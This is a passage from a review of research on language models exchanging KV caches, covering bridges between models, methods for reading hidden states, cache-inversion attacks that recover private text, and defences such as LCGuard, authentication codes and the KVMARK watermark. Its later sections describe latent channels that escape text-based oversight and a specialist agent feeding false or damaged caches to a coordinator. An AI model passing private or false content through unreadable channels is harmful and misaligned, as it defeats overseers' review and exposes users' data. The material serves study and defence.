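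Most of the evidence for this comes from one receiver and one task. The researchers also tested seven models, from Pythia-70M to Qwen2.5-3B, by replacing all their keys with the closest keys from other passages, and none scored above 0.8%. But a key from another passage may belong to a different word, so a cache made entirely of such keys may no longer represent the text. The failure is therefore weak evidence about a bridge that tries to translate the right text.

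As the researchers acknowledge, short factual recall may also be unusually sensitive to error, because one phrase has to receive more attention than any other. A task that draws on many parts of a text might tolerate more error.

The largest gap is that they tested no bridge fitted to the receiver's own caches. They reasonably exclude such bridges from their claim, because Heo and colleagues' linear maps worked as replacements for Qwen3-32B while leaving about a fifth of the variation in its keys unexplained. A fitted map can evidently work with errors far larger than the noise that disabled Qwen2.5-1.5B, perhaps because those errors fall mostly in directions that attention ignores.

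### CacheFuse: averaging two caches

Another method from October 2026 seems at first to contradict these results. In CacheFuse, Khare mixes the caches of two Qwen3 models number by number, without training a bridge:

$$C_{\text{fused}} = \theta\, C_{\text{sender}} + (1-\theta)\, C_{\text{receiver}}.$$

The weight $\theta$ ranges from 0, which leaves the receiver's cache unchanged, to 1, which replaces it with the sender's. At 0.2, a sender's value of 10 and a receiver's value of 5 combine to give 6. Both models read the same question first, and the model pairs are the equally shaped ones from Khare's replacement tests.

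The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the weight in brackets. For the text column, the sender writes a one-sentence hint, following C2C's instruction not to give the answer.

| Sender → receiver, test | Receiver alone | Best weight on the test | Weight chosen on training questions | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B → 4B, ARC-Challenge | 87.0 | 91.7 (0.6) | 91.2 (0.7) | 90.2 |
| 8B → 4B, OpenBookQA | 78.0 | 86.6 (0.5) | 84.4 (0.4) | 83.8 |
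| 4B → 8B, ARC-Challenge | 91.2 | 91.7 (0.5) | 91.6 (0.3) | 92.0 |
| 4B → 8B, OpenBookQA | 85.0 | 86.0 (0.3) | 85.8–86.0 (0.5 or 0.3) | 87.8 |
| 1.7B → 0.6B, ARC-Challenge | 52.7 | 61.1 (0.2) | 61.1 (0.2) | 59.4 |
| 1.7B → 0.6B, OpenBookQA | 53.6 | 54.6 (0.2) | 53.4 (0.3) | 52.4 |
| 0.6B → 1.7B, ARC-Challenge | 73.9 | 74.7 (0.1) | 73.6 (0.2) | 70.3 |
| 0.6B → 1.7B, OpenBookQA | 65.4 | 66.2 (0.1) | 65.2 (0.2) | 61.6 |

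The paper's headline gain of 8.6 points is for Qwen3-4B on OpenBookQA, using the weight that worked best on the test questions. Choosing the weight on training questions reduces the gain to 6.4 points. In three of the eight rows, the receiver did slightly worse with a weight chosen this way than it did alone.

The large gains came from larger senders. With the best weights, Qwen3-4B beat the 8B model working alone on all four tests in the paper, by 0.5 to 1.6 points. These margins are small, and choosing the weights on the test favours CacheFuse. On ARC-Challenge, the 8B model alone produced its first token in 80 milliseconds, compared with 121 for CacheFuse, which has to run both models, and 1,469 for the text exchange.

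Unlike C2C's gains, CacheFuse's must depend on the other model's cache. Averaging a cache with an identical one changes nothing, so a copy of the receiver could not produce any gain, and CacheFuse has no trained network that could produce it instead. The gain could still come from a general shift in how the receiver chooses between options rather than from what the sender computed about the question. Khare compared CacheFuse with each model alone, full replacement and text, but did not test for this by mixing in a cache from the wrong question.

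The findings conflict only if the first study is taken to show that another model's cache entries can never replace the receiver's own. CacheFuse does overwrite the receiver's entries with a mixture, and it fits only one weight to the receiver. Even full replacement had worked fairly well from Qwen3-8B to Qwen3-4B.

The smaller pair's results agree better with the first study. With Qwen3-1.7B as receiver, accuracy on ARC-Challenge fell from 69.8% to 33.8% when the weight rose from 0.4 to 0.5. But Qwen3-0.6B improved at a weight of 0.2. If the two models' vectors were equally long and at right angles, the mixture at that weight would have a cosine of 0.97 with the receiver's original cache, well below the cosine at which noise disabled Qwen2.5-1.5B. Khare does not report the actual cosines. Both models had also read the question, so the receiver only had to choose an option, which is easier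 than producing a missing phrase.

### Two caches, one receiver

A receiver that reads another model's cache alongside its own has to distinguish the two, but the softmax doesn't record which cache an entry came from. In Xu's study of self-other confusion, two copies of a model had different priorities, and the receiver also had to identify which priority it was using and which its partner had. The table gives the percentage of answers that name the partner's priority when the partner's cache overlaps the receiver's token positions and when it comes before them.

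| Question to the receiver | Qwen3-4B, overlapping | Qwen3-4B, in front | Llama-3.1-8B, overlapping | Llama-3.1-8B, in front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which priority did you get at the start? | 49.3 | 5.0 | 49.1 | 43.4 |
| Which priority are you using now? | 48.4 | 6.5 | 49.5 | 5.8 |
| Which priority did your partner get? | 17.3 | 12.8 | 41.0 | 31.5 |

Naming the partner's priority is an error in the first row but the correct answer in the last. Llama's results are odd because, with the cache in front, its answers almost always gave its own priority as the one it was using but often gave the partner's as the one it had started with.

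The errors in the overlapping layout depend on what the priorities are rather than which copy holds them. When Xu swapped the two copies' priorities, the priority that had won before still tended to win. In Qwen, "lowest cost" lost in 78% to 90% of answers, whichever copy held it. The models also confused facts about a third person. When the two caches gave different priorities for a bystander, both models used the partner's version about half the time.

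The effect of moving the partner's cache in front of the receiver's own depends on which fact is in dispute. In a further test with Qwen, the two caches also held different values for a delivery surcharge. The move reduced the share of answers with the partner's priority from 53.8% to 7.5%, but the share with the partner's surcharge only from 50.4% to 42.2%.

Doubling the weight of the partner's entries in attention raised the error in the first row. With overlapping caches, the error rose to 95.8% for Qwen and 85.1% for Llama. With the partner's cache in front, it rose to 36.3% for Qwen and 72.4% for Llama. Disconnecting the partner's cache before the questions cut Qwen's error at double weight from 97.1% to 1.3%, but it also removed most of what the receiver could report about its partner.

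These figures come from tests of copies of one model, linked by Xu's own software, on one kind of invented task. As Xu points out, they do not cover C2C, which merges the two caches instead of placing them side by side. CacheFuse also merges them, so the figures do not cover it either. Each entry in a merged cache mixes both models' numbers, so there are no separate positions to move. No one has tested whether receivers in such systems confuse themselves with their partners.

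## 2025 and 2026: attempts to read what crosses a bridge

Researchers can study what one model passed to another by examining the sender's cache before conversion, the converted cache that the receiver uses, or the weights of the bridge. The original cache contains the information available to send, the converted cache contains what arrived, and the weights limit what can cross in any exchange. Researchers have made the most progress with unconverted states. As of November 2026, no published study appears to have used a converted cache to describe in words what the sender had computed.

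### Recovering the text behind a cache

*Shadow in the Cache* (Luo, Shao and colleagues, 2025) tested how much of a user's text an attacker could recover from a stored KV cache. Cloud services often store caches unencrypted because encrypting gigabytes of data would slow the model down. The paper assumed that the attacker has the cache and the model's weights, as a company hosting the model would.

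Their first method reverses the model's arithmetic. In the first layer, a token's key comes from its embedding through a known matrix and a known rotation, so anyone with the weights can try to undo both and look up the token. This requires an invertible matrix, which older models such as LLaMA-7B have because every attention head stores its own keys and values. Newer models share keys and values between heads, so they store too few numbers to invert. In Qwen3-4B, one layer's keys and values for a token come to 2,048 numbers, while the hidden state behind them has 2,560, so different hidden states can produce the same entry. In deeper layers, even a successful inversion would give a hidden state that mixes information from many tokens.

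The second method runs the model forwards on candidate tokens and looks for the one whose cache entry matches the stored entry. This works at any layer. The third gives the model the whole cache and prompts it to repeat the previous content.

The table shows the BERTScore similarity between the recovered text and the original for 1,000 real chat messages. Identical texts score 1, and failed attempts scored about 0.1 or less. For the search, the researchers first calibrated the matching on known text.

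| Cache from | Weights used | Inversion, first layer | Search, first / middle / last layer | Asking the model to repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | The same | 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.77 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | The same | 0.07 | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | The same | 0.23 | 1.00 / 0.98 / 1.00 | 0.42 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | The original LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.08 | 0.89 / 0.26 / 0.76 | 0.61 |
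| LLaMA-2-7B | LLaMA-7B | 0.07 | 0.08 / 0.06 / 0.06 | 0.09 |

The calibrated search recovered nearly everything from any single layer when it used the correct weights. It scored between 0.45 and 0.92 without calibration. It still worked in the first and last layers when it used the model's weights from before fine-tuning.

Luo and colleagues call the last row a cross-architecture test, but LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-2-7B have nearly the same design. They differ mainly in their learned weights, so the search fails for the same reason that a receiver can't use another model's cache without a bridge. It would also fail on the latent thoughts in LatentMAS, because no token in the vocabulary produces them.

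An auditor who runs both models usually has the sender's prompt already, but lacks an account of what the sender inferred from it. In the earlier example, perfect recovery of the prompt would return the question of which river flows through Vienna, without the answer "Danube". An auditor can confirm a recovered prompt by running it through the model and comparing caches, but has no such check for a claim about what the model inferred.

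### Putting a hidden state into words

The simplest way to interpret a hidden state is to project it onto the vocabulary. A model chooses its next token by multiplying its final hidden state by an output matrix, which gives every token a score. Researchers can apply the same matrix to a hidden state from an earlier layer and see which tokens score highest. If "Danube" ranks first before the model has written anything, the hidden state probably already contained that answer.

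This method gives only single tokens. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) extends it to phrases by computing a direction for each candidate phrase and comparing it with the hidden state. Neither method applies directly to a KV cache, because a key in Qwen3-4B has 128 numbers and the output matrix takes vectors of 2,560. Messages that enter at the receiver's input layer are easier to match to tokens, especially in StateBridge, which moves its vectors towards token embeddings.

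Patchscopes, a 2024 method, inserts a hidden state into a model that is processing a different prompt that asks for a description. It requires no training, but the model has never learned to read such vectors in that position. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, contrasts Patchscopes on this point with later methods that train for the task.

LatentQA is one of these. It fine-tunes a language model to answer questions about hidden states, using examples that pair hidden states with questions and correct answers. If the examples are too few or too similar, the model may memorise superficial associations instead. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) uses a more diverse set of training tasks. An activation oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model under study that takes one vector per token in place of ordinary text and answers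 questions about those vectors. The paper reports that its oracles match or exceed the best existing interpretability methods on auditing tests.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes an autoencoder with two parts, both adapted from copies of the model under study. A verbaliser writes a description of a hidden state, and a reconstructor turns the description back into a vector. Training rewards descriptions that let the reconstructor recover the original vector's direction. The method needs no questions or labelled answers.

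### How much the descriptions recover

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these methods on the same 1,560 texts of up to 64 tokens. Each method received only the hidden state of a text's last token and had to answer one question about the text's gist and another about a detail. A language model judged the answers, and the table gives average scores out of 100. SelfIE is a relative of Patchscopes, UAV trains a small network to convert hidden states for the describing model, and AVPO is the paper's own method.

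| Method | Model that writes the description | Llama-3.1-8B, gist / detail | Mistral-Small-24B, gist / detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | The model under study | 1.8 / 3.6 | 2.3 / 1.2 |
| SelfIE | The model under study | 10.8 / 13.2 | 4.3 / 4.6 |
| Activation oracle | The model under study | 38.0 / 46.5 | 45.0 / 54.2 |
| LatentQA | The model under study | 42.2 / 52.7 | 48.4 / 54.8 |
| UAV | Qwen3-4B | 39.7 / 48.1 | 38.4 / 48.2 |
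| AVPO | The model under study | 59.3 / 62.4 | 57.2 / 60.2 |
| AVPO | Qwen3-4B | 62.5 / 62.3 | 63.7 / 64.0 |

AVPO reconstructs the text from the hidden state, and a separate model then answers questions from the reconstruction alone. A person can read the reconstruction to see whether an error came from it or from the answering model. Training favours the better of several attempted reconstructions.

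The model that judged the answers also supplied the training signal for AVPO, which probably inflates AVPO's scores. The training also made outputs more repetitive. When Qwen3-4B described the Llama states, at least half of the four-word sequences were repeats in 37% of the reconstructions, up from 1.5% before AVPO. Surprisingly, most methods scored higher on details than on gist, perhaps because some detail questions were easy to guess. The main comparison doesn't test the describing model without a hidden state, so it's unclear how much guessing contributes.

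The Qwen3-4B rows show that one model can describe another's hidden states after a small trained network converts them. The network turns a Llama or Mistral vector into 64 input vectors for Qwen3-4B. But Zhao and colleagues trained it to produce descriptions, and it converts a single hidden state rather than a cache. The scores also measure how well the source text is recovered, so they are weak evidence of what the model concluded from that text.

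Critics of activation explainers similarly object that an explainer may reconstruct the nearby text and comment on that. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls this text inversion and tests for it with twelve models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without ever saying it. Explainers trained on the original models named the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions. They could not have copied the word, since it was not in the text, but an explainer that had recovered the hints could have guessed it from them.

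### Right topic, unreliable details

A description can be accurate enough to identify a hidden state and still be wrong in the details a reviewer needs. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested this on one released autoencoder, using its reconstructor to decide which of two descriptions better fitted a hidden state. The correct description fitted better than one from a different conversation in all 320 comparisons, but it fitted better than a copy with one claim made false only 60.2% of the time. The second result could be chance, since it comes from 35 cases and has a standard error of 6.7 points.

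This happens because training rewards a description when it can be used to reconstruct the original vector, but does not require it to rule out similar accounts. If a text is about an awards ceremony on 9 March 2002, a description with the wrong date may still produce almost the same vector.

Denamganaï also had to assume that the autoencoder's description was true. If a detail in it was already invented, his edit replaced one invention with another, and there was no reason to expect the reconstructor to do better with either. In either case, a reader can't rely on the details. He also tested only claims that could be checked against the conversation, which should be easier than claims about the model's plans or conclusions.

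Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that as training proceeds, the descriptions become better at predicting a model's behaviour but also contain more unsupported details. The unsupported details arise partly because the reconstructor outputs a single vector, so two descriptions that fit quite different sets of hidden states can score equally if those sets have the same average. The paper's alternative, Flow-NLA, models the whole set of hidden states that fit a description. It kept the predictive gains and slowed the growth of unsupported details.

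Oracles also leave things out. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites another team's finding that about half of the free-text answers from released Qwen3 oracles were too generic to check. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines fine-tuned oracles that fail to name particular concepts. A hidden state can contain a concept that the oracle cannot name, so an oracle's failure to mention a concept is weak evidence that it is absent.

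### Asking the receiver what it received

None of these studies applied an explainer to a cache converted from another model, and doing so would be difficult. The explainers take hidden states as input, not keys and values. One could run the receiver on the converted cache and explain the receiver's hidden states, but these would mix the message with the receiver's processing of its own prompt. The explainer might also do badly on them because it was trained on states from ordinary text.

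A simpler approach is to ask the receiver to restate the message. The closest experiment is the first training stage of Draft-KV. Wu and colleagues trained a bridge to make messages readable before using them to answer questions. The sender processed a text of up to 128 tokens that included a random key. The receiver got only the converted cache and an instruction to output the hidden message exactly, and the researchers adjusted the bridge until the receiver's predictions matched the text.

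For messages from Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen2.5-0.5B, the receiver's average loss was 3.71 nats per token without the cache and 0.60 with it. A loss of $L$ corresponds to a typical probability of $e^{-L}$ for the correct token, so this probability rose from about 2% to 55%. The converted cache conveyed much of the wording. However, the receiver was given the correct previous tokens at each step, so these figures don't show how accurately it could reproduce a whole message unaided.

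This reading recovers the sender's text, with the same limitation as recovering text from an unconverted cache. It also requires a bridge trained for the purpose. C2C's fuser was not trained this way, and a receiver using it may be unable to restate a message that still affects its answers.

The receiver's account may also be incomplete or invented. When Luo and colleagues asked models to repeat the content of their own caches, the output had an average BERTScore of only 0.58, although the search showed that the full text was recoverable. Qwen3.5 refused to repeat some access codes after receiving a cache from Qwen3.8. Invention is harder to notice. In the StateBridge example, a reviewer could have assumed that "koilonychia" was part of the message, though the word may have come from the receiver's training. Xu's receivers adopted a partner's priorities and reported them as their own, so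 a receiver may be unable to identify which content came from the message.

### Looking inside the bridge

The weights of a bridge can be examined without any message. A linear map is the easiest case because it treats every input in the same way. Its singular value decomposition splits it into separate channels. If a sender's key $k$ is a row vector and the map is the matrix $W$, then

$$kW = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(k\cdot u_i)\,v_i^\top .$$

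Each channel takes the key's component along $u_i$, multiplies it by $\sigma_i$, and writes the result along $v_i$ in the receiver's space. If $\sigma_1 = 3$ and $\sigma_2 = 0.1$, the first channel scales its input by thirty times as much as the second.

Draft-KV uses maps of this kind in four layers. When a Qwen3 model sends to Qwen2.5-0.5B, each map reduces 1,024 numbers to 128, so it has at most 128 channels. At least 896 independent directions in the sender's keys at that layer therefore have no effect on the map's output. This follows from the weights alone and holds for any message. However, the sender may store the same content in several directions, some of which do pass through the map.

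Each of the four layers has one map for keys and one for values, so the eight maps have at most 1,024 channels in total. A person could inspect each channel by finding the tokens that activate it most strongly. The linear maps that Heo and colleagues fitted to Qwen3-32B would have up to 131,072 channels, too many to inspect by hand. A strong channel may also have little effect if the receiver's queries barely overlap with the direction it writes in.

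C2C's fuser doesn't split up this way. By Wu and colleagues' count, it has 348 times as many weights as Draft-KV's bridge, and its layers are nonlinear, so the effect of a small change depends on the input. For example, the function $\max(0, x-1)$ has a slope of 0 at $x = 0.5$ and 1 at $x = 2$, so a network of such units can ignore a direction in one message and depend on it in the next. The fuser also takes the receiver's cache as input, so the same sender entry can produce different changes for different receiver prompts. The networks in Chen and colleagues' dense alignment are nonlinear too, but each takes one key or value from one KV group, which would make them easier to study separately.

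Measuring the fuser's output can still be informative. Wu and colleagues gave the released C2C fuser the receiver's actual cache together with sender caches from five other questions, averaged the five outputs, and let the receiver answer from the average. The receiver kept 93% to 96% of the accuracy it had with the sender cache from the right question. With Draft-KV, using Qwen3-1.7B as the sender, the same procedure reduced the receiver's accuracy on MMLU-Redux from 65.1% to 33.2%, below the 37.5% it scored alone.

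Most of the released C2C fuser's contribution on these tests thus doesn't depend on the current message, so a description of the message would miss it. The average does have some content, since the other questions came from the same benchmark and, on MMLU-Redux, from the same subject. It may help the receiver give the right kind of answer.

### What gates reveal

Many bridges have gates that scale what they add to the receiver, but these gates are only a partial guide to where information crosses. It is certain that nothing passes through a closed gate. When Wu and colleagues disabled Draft-KV's connection, the receiver's output was identical to what it produced on its own.

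An open gate shows only that something can pass. Nearly all of C2C's gates were open after general training, yet the released fuser worked just as well with the wrong message on shared questions. The size of a gate is also hard to interpret, because the network before it can compensate by making the change larger or smaller. A gate of 0.1 applied to a change of 50 adds more than a gate of 1 applied to a change of 2. Draft-KV's gates can be negative, which reverses the sign of what the receiver reads, but a gate's value still doesn't show what the content is.

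The effect of a channel also varies from one use to another. In tests by Chen and colleagues, copies of Qwen3-4B needed far more KV groups when the receiver had not seen the question. Their bridge still learns one fixed gate per group for both situations, so a group's gate can't show how much the receiver relies on that group in a particular exchange.

### Predicting what an altered message will do

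A good reading of a message should let someone predict how the message affects the receiver. Given descriptions of two converted messages and the receiver's prompt, that person should be able to say how the receiver's answers will differ.

Suppose one message is described as "the sender thinks the river is the Danube" and another as "the sender thinks the river is the Rhine". The receiver should then lean towards "Danube" with the first message and "Rhine" with the second. If two messages get the same description but lead the receiver to different answers, the reading has missed something that affects the answer. If the descriptions differ but the receiver's behaviour doesn't, either the reading is wrong or the receiver ignores that part of the message.

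The test needs a baseline, because a reader who knows the sender's prompt could often predict the receiver's answer without any description. The best comparison would keep the prompt fixed and change only what the sender concludes, for example by using two versions of the sender fine-tuned on different facts. Text inversion would then fail, since it gives the same description for both versions. The messages should also differ only slightly, because Denamganaï's autoencoder would score perfectly if they concerned different conversations but might do no better than chance if they differed in one claim.

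Some studies have run parts of this test. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* keeps the candidate phrases fixed and swaps the hidden state to see whether the phrases' ranking changes. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* describes its wrong-cache control as a version of activation patching, in which researchers replace part of a model's internal state and observe the effect on its output. Gazzaev and colleagues came closest to the full test by changing one fact and checking whether the receiver's answer changed to match. But they predicted the answer from the fact itself rather than from a description of the message, and their models were copies of each other.

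No published study appears to have decoded a fuser between different models and tested the reading in this way. Draft-KV would be a better place to start than the released C2C fuser, because Draft-KV's receiver depends on the message. With Qwen3-1.7B as the sender, giving the receiver another question's message made it miss 62% of the ARC-Challenge questions it had answered correctly.

### Should the models keep a text record?

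Since no one can yet read a converted cache reliably, one response is to require models to also write their messages as text. A person can search, quote and read a text record without access to either model, and it takes up far less space than a cache.

The main objection is that text may not reflect what the model computed. Deng and colleagues call it "a lossy projection of a much richer internal state". In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, a student has one beaker of salt water and one of acid, both unlabelled, and the models must say what the student should do. Qwen3-1.7B wrote that mixing the substances should be avoided, then chose the option of mixing them. A reviewer can't tell from its explanation why it chose that answer.

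But a record of what the sender communicated doesn't have to explain how the sender reached its conclusion. When text is the only channel, the reviewer sees everything the receiver got, even if the sender's explanation is wrong. The reviewer loses that advantage if the system sends a cache and stores text alongside it as a record. In the beaker example, the receiver also chose mixing when it read the draft as text. When it got the draft's converted cache, it chose to discard the samples safely, as it had done alone. That was the right answer, but nobody could have predicted it from the written draft.

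Text can also mislead if models trained together develop private meanings for ordinary words. One way to test for this is to have an unrelated model paraphrase the message and see whether the paraphrase still works. When Denamganaï did this with the autoencoder's descriptions, the reconstructed vectors moved by only 2.1% of the distance to another state's description, so he found no sign of a private code. Nobody can run this test on a cache without first being able to read it.

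Producing a record slows the exchange, mainly because the sender has to write it. An exchange between Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-0.5B through Draft-KV took 12.02 seconds on average-length questions from MMLU-Redux, including 11.87 seconds to write the draft. C2C took 0.10 seconds for the same pair, but the receiver was less accurate with C2C than alone.

It is less clear how much accuracy models would lose under a text-only rule. Sending drafts through Draft-KV beat sending the same drafts as text in 33 of 35 comparisons on shared questions, but only the bridge had been trained for the task. Deng and colleagues cite a controlled study by Wenzel in which a latent channel matched text but never exceeded it. *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026) describes one compromise, a hybrid of text and latent messages, as an attempt to preserve more control.

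Privacy can also conflict with review. Any method that lets an auditor recover text from a cache also helps an eavesdropper with the same access. *KVMARK* (2026) describes LCGuard, a system that transforms caches before transmission to make sensitive inputs harder to recover, which could also hinder auditors.

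## 2026: detecting altered caches and limiting private content

Operators of multi-agent systems usually check the text that agents write and the tools they call. These checks miss any cache that one agent passes to another. An agent could read a patient's record, write a harmless summary, and pass on a cache from which someone could recover the record. Researchers have developed safeguards that don't require anyone to read the cache. Some try to remove private content before the agent sends the cache, and others test whether the cache changed on the way.

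### LCGuard: training against an eavesdropper

Asif, Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *LCGuard*, published in May, describe a small network that changes a cache before an agent sends it. If $k$ is the vector of a token's keys, the agent sends

$$k' = k + W_2\,\sigma\big(W_1\,\mathrm{LN}(k)\big),$$

where LN rescales the numbers to a standard average and spread, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. $W_1$ reduces the vector to a quarter of its length and $W_2$ expands it again. Another network does the same for the values.

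The researchers train these networks against an adversary, a model that reads the changed caches and tries to reproduce the agents' private inputs. The two sides take turns. The adversary learns to lower its reconstruction loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$, and the defence learns to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} - \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}},$$

so it tries to preserve performance on the task while making the adversary fail. A larger $\beta$ favours privacy over the task.

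A language model measures leakage by judging whether the adversary's reconstruction means the same as the private input. The table gives results in per cent for four copies of Qwen3-4B on PrivacyLens, a benchmark of tasks involving private information.

| Protection | Private inputs recovered | Task accuracy | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (LatentMAS) | 87.1 | 72.0 | 78.0 |
| Agents trained to keep private content out of their outputs | 84.5 | 70.0 | 61.2 |
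| Random noise added to the cache | 33.2 | 42.0 | 28.5 |
| LCGuard | 21.6 | 71.0 | 71.0 |

Checking outputs is not enough, because the agents in the second row disclosed less in their written outputs, but the adversary recovered almost as much from their caches. Across all the models and benchmarks in the paper, LCGuard lowered task accuracy by 1 to 4 points and helpfulness by up to 14. It kept most of the speed advantage, taking 28% as long as a text exchange, compared with 24% for unprotected caches.

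For LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, the helpfulness and recovery figures for PrivacyLens match those for a different benchmark to three decimal places for every method. Separate measurements are unlikely to agree so closely, so these figures should be checked.

### What a stronger adversary might recover

LCGuard's results cover only the adversaries tested, and a better one might recover more. When Asif and colleagues varied the adversary's size, a small network recovered 28.5% of private inputs, a medium one 32.0%, and a large one, which still had only four layers, 36.5%. They acknowledge that they offer no formal guarantee.

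The design also leaves much of the cache unchanged. One layer of Qwen3-4B stores 1,024 key numbers per token, so the correction passes through a bottleneck of 256 and can change the keys in at most 256 independent directions, leaving at least 768 unchanged. The researchers apply the correction only to the final layer, while LatentMAS sends every layer. If the other layers are sent unprotected, an eavesdropper can use those.

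An eavesdropper could also test candidate tokens against the converted cache, a search that recovered nearly all the text from unconverted caches. An eavesdropper who knew the correction could apply it to each candidate before comparing. The search would then fail only if the correction made different tokens' entries nearly identical. The adversary in these tests did not try this search.

### When one of several senders is unreliable

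In June 2026, *When Latent Agents Lie*, by Luís Brito and Carlos Baquero, examined a different risk, that a sender's cache contains something false or damaged. Their system splits the evidence for a question among several specialists. Each specialist writes a short statement and passes its full cache to a coordinator, which answers the question. In the text condition, the coordinator gets only the statements. All the agents in a run are copies of one model.

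With reliable specialists, caches worked better than statements. The table gives exact match in per cent.

| Test and model | Questions | Statements | Caches |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenBench, Qwen3-4B | 65 | 23.1 | 33.8 |
| HiddenBench, Qwen3-8B | 65 | 26.2 | 41.5 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-4B | 7,405 | 24.4 | 45.0 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-8B | 7,405 | 37.8 | 52.8 |

The text baseline is weak because a specialist's short statement may leave out the fact the coordinator needs, while its cache holds all the evidence it read. On HiddenBench, a single Qwen3-4B that read all the evidence as text scored 27.7%, getting four fewer questions right than the system that passed caches. The caches averaged 279 megabytes per question.

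The researchers then made one specialist unreliable. In one test it argued for a wrong answer, and in the others its cache was damaged while its written statement still looked plausible. The next table shows how two filters helped with Qwen3-4B on HiddenBench. One checks the statements, and the other looks for caches whose numbers are unusually large. The system scored 32.3% in the same runs when every specialist was reliable.

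| Fault in one specialist | No filter | Filter reads statements | Filter measures caches |
|---|---|---|---|
| False evidence | 23.1 | 20.0 | Not tested |
| Crude damage, first kind | 0.0 | 15.4 | 33.8 |
| Crude damage, second kind | 0.0 | 13.8 | 38.5 |
| Damage that keeps the measured size normal | 7.7 | Not tested | 7.7 |

The filter that read the statements was little better than chance at spotting false evidence. It rejected 33 of the 65 unreliable specialists and 89 of the 188 honest ones. The filter that measured the caches caught all the crude damage without rejecting any honest specialist, but it caught none of the damage that left the measurement normal. A trained detector also missed all 65 damaged caches in the hardest test. That kind of damage required access to the coordinator's weights, which makes it less likely in practice.

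The text system never collapsed in this way. It scored 28% to 32% under comparable faults in the statements, higher than the 23.1% it scored without faults. With only 65 questions, that increase may be chance, but the fall from 32.3% to zero is too large to be chance.

### Checking that a cache arrived unchanged

Brito and Baquero got better results on a narrower problem, detecting changes to a cache after an honest specialist has produced it. They attach a message authentication code, a short string computed from the cache and a secret key. The code also covers the specialist's identity, the model, the session and the written statement. The receiver recomputes the code, which differs if the cache has changed.

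The check accepted all 774 unaltered caches and rejected all 295 altered ones. Authentication codes are designed to do this, so the perfect score is expected. Most of the test records held descriptions of the caches rather than all their numbers, but in a separate test on actual caches, the check rejected every change the researchers tried.

After a failed check, the coordinator can either ignore the specialist or fall back on the specialist's statement. On HiddenBench, the coordinator scored 33.8% when it ignored the specialist and 18.5% when it used the statement. On 100 HotpotQA questions, the two options were nearly equal, at 45% and 46%.

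### KVMARK: a pattern hidden in the numbers

In *KVMARK*, Marjan Beheshti and Ronghua Xu put the check inside the cache. The sender adds a faint pattern, a watermark, to 16 of the 128 numbers in every key and value. A secret key determines which 16, and whether each goes up or down:

$$\tilde v = v + \alpha s, \qquad s = \pm 1.$$

To find the pattern, the verifier multiplies each number by its expected sign $s$ and averages the results. Because $s^2 = 1$, the watermark adds $\alpha$ to each product, while the cache's own numbers tend to cancel. Suppose four numbers are 0.3, 0.2, −0.2 and −0.3, and the signs are +, −, − and +. Multiplying and averaging gives 0. With a watermark of $\alpha = 0.1$, the numbers become 0.4, 0.1, −0.3 and −0.2, and the average is 0.1. KVMARK scales the average into a score of at most 1 and accepts a cache that scores above 0.01.

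The researchers tested four copies of Qwen3-4B linked by LatentMAS on 500 GSM8K problems, which gave 1,500 transfers. The paper's main result, 100% detection with no false positives, comes from comparing the right secret key with wrong ones on *unaltered* caches. The right key scored at least 0.291, and wrong keys scored at most 0.007. On shorter caches, 0.4% of wrong keys passed.

The tests with altered caches do not show that harmful changes to the cache break the watermark. It is called fragile because such changes are supposed to break it.

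| Cache | Average score | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.307 | 92.4% |
| Rounded to 8 bits per number | 0.296 | 93.0% |
| Targeted alteration | 0.302 | 1.4% |
| Strong random alteration | 0.036 | 1.0% |

Beheshti and Xu count the altered caches as detected because the watermark was still there. But under their own rule, a cache passes if it scores above 0.01, so the verifier would have accepted caches that ruined nearly every answer. A stricter threshold wouldn't solve the problem, since harmless rounding lowered the score more than the targeted alteration did.

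Scores for individual layers were more informative. When the researchers altered the values in 17 of the 36 layers, the average score dropped in exactly those 17. However, they found the drops by comparing altered caches with the originals across 500 problems. A receiver has only the cache it was sent, so detecting a drop would require knowing how much each layer's score normally varies. The paper gives no false-alarm rate for this case.

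KVMARK is better at detecting that someone has *replaced* a cache. When the secret key also depends on the question, a cache from an earlier question passed verification in only 1 of 500 attempts. Because later agents add to the cache without changing earlier entries, a verifier at the end of the chain can look for the first agent's watermark. The verifier found it in all 500 normal runs, but in at most 5 of 500 runs where an agent in between had discarded its input and started a new cache.

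The watermark had no clear effect on accuracy, but the current software is slow. Adding and checking it took 378 milliseconds for 14 tokens, and the time grows in proportion to length, so 200 tokens would take more than five seconds. The researchers expect a version written for graphics processors to be much faster.

### An intact cache can still be false

A watermark and an authentication code can show where a cache came from and that nobody changed it, but not whether its content is true or whether the receiver should have it. Suppose a sender's cache contains, by mistake or on purpose, the false claim that the Rhine flows through Vienna. If the sender adds a valid watermark and authentication code, both checks pass, as they should, because the receiver has exactly what the sender produced.

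Both papers acknowledge this limit. Brito and Baquero's method doesn't protect against a specialist that authenticates its own false cache, and KVMARK doesn't detect an agent that reads its input, adds a valid watermark and passes on misleading content. LCGuard doesn't solve this problem either, because it learns to hide private inputs and doesn't test whether the remaining content is accurate.

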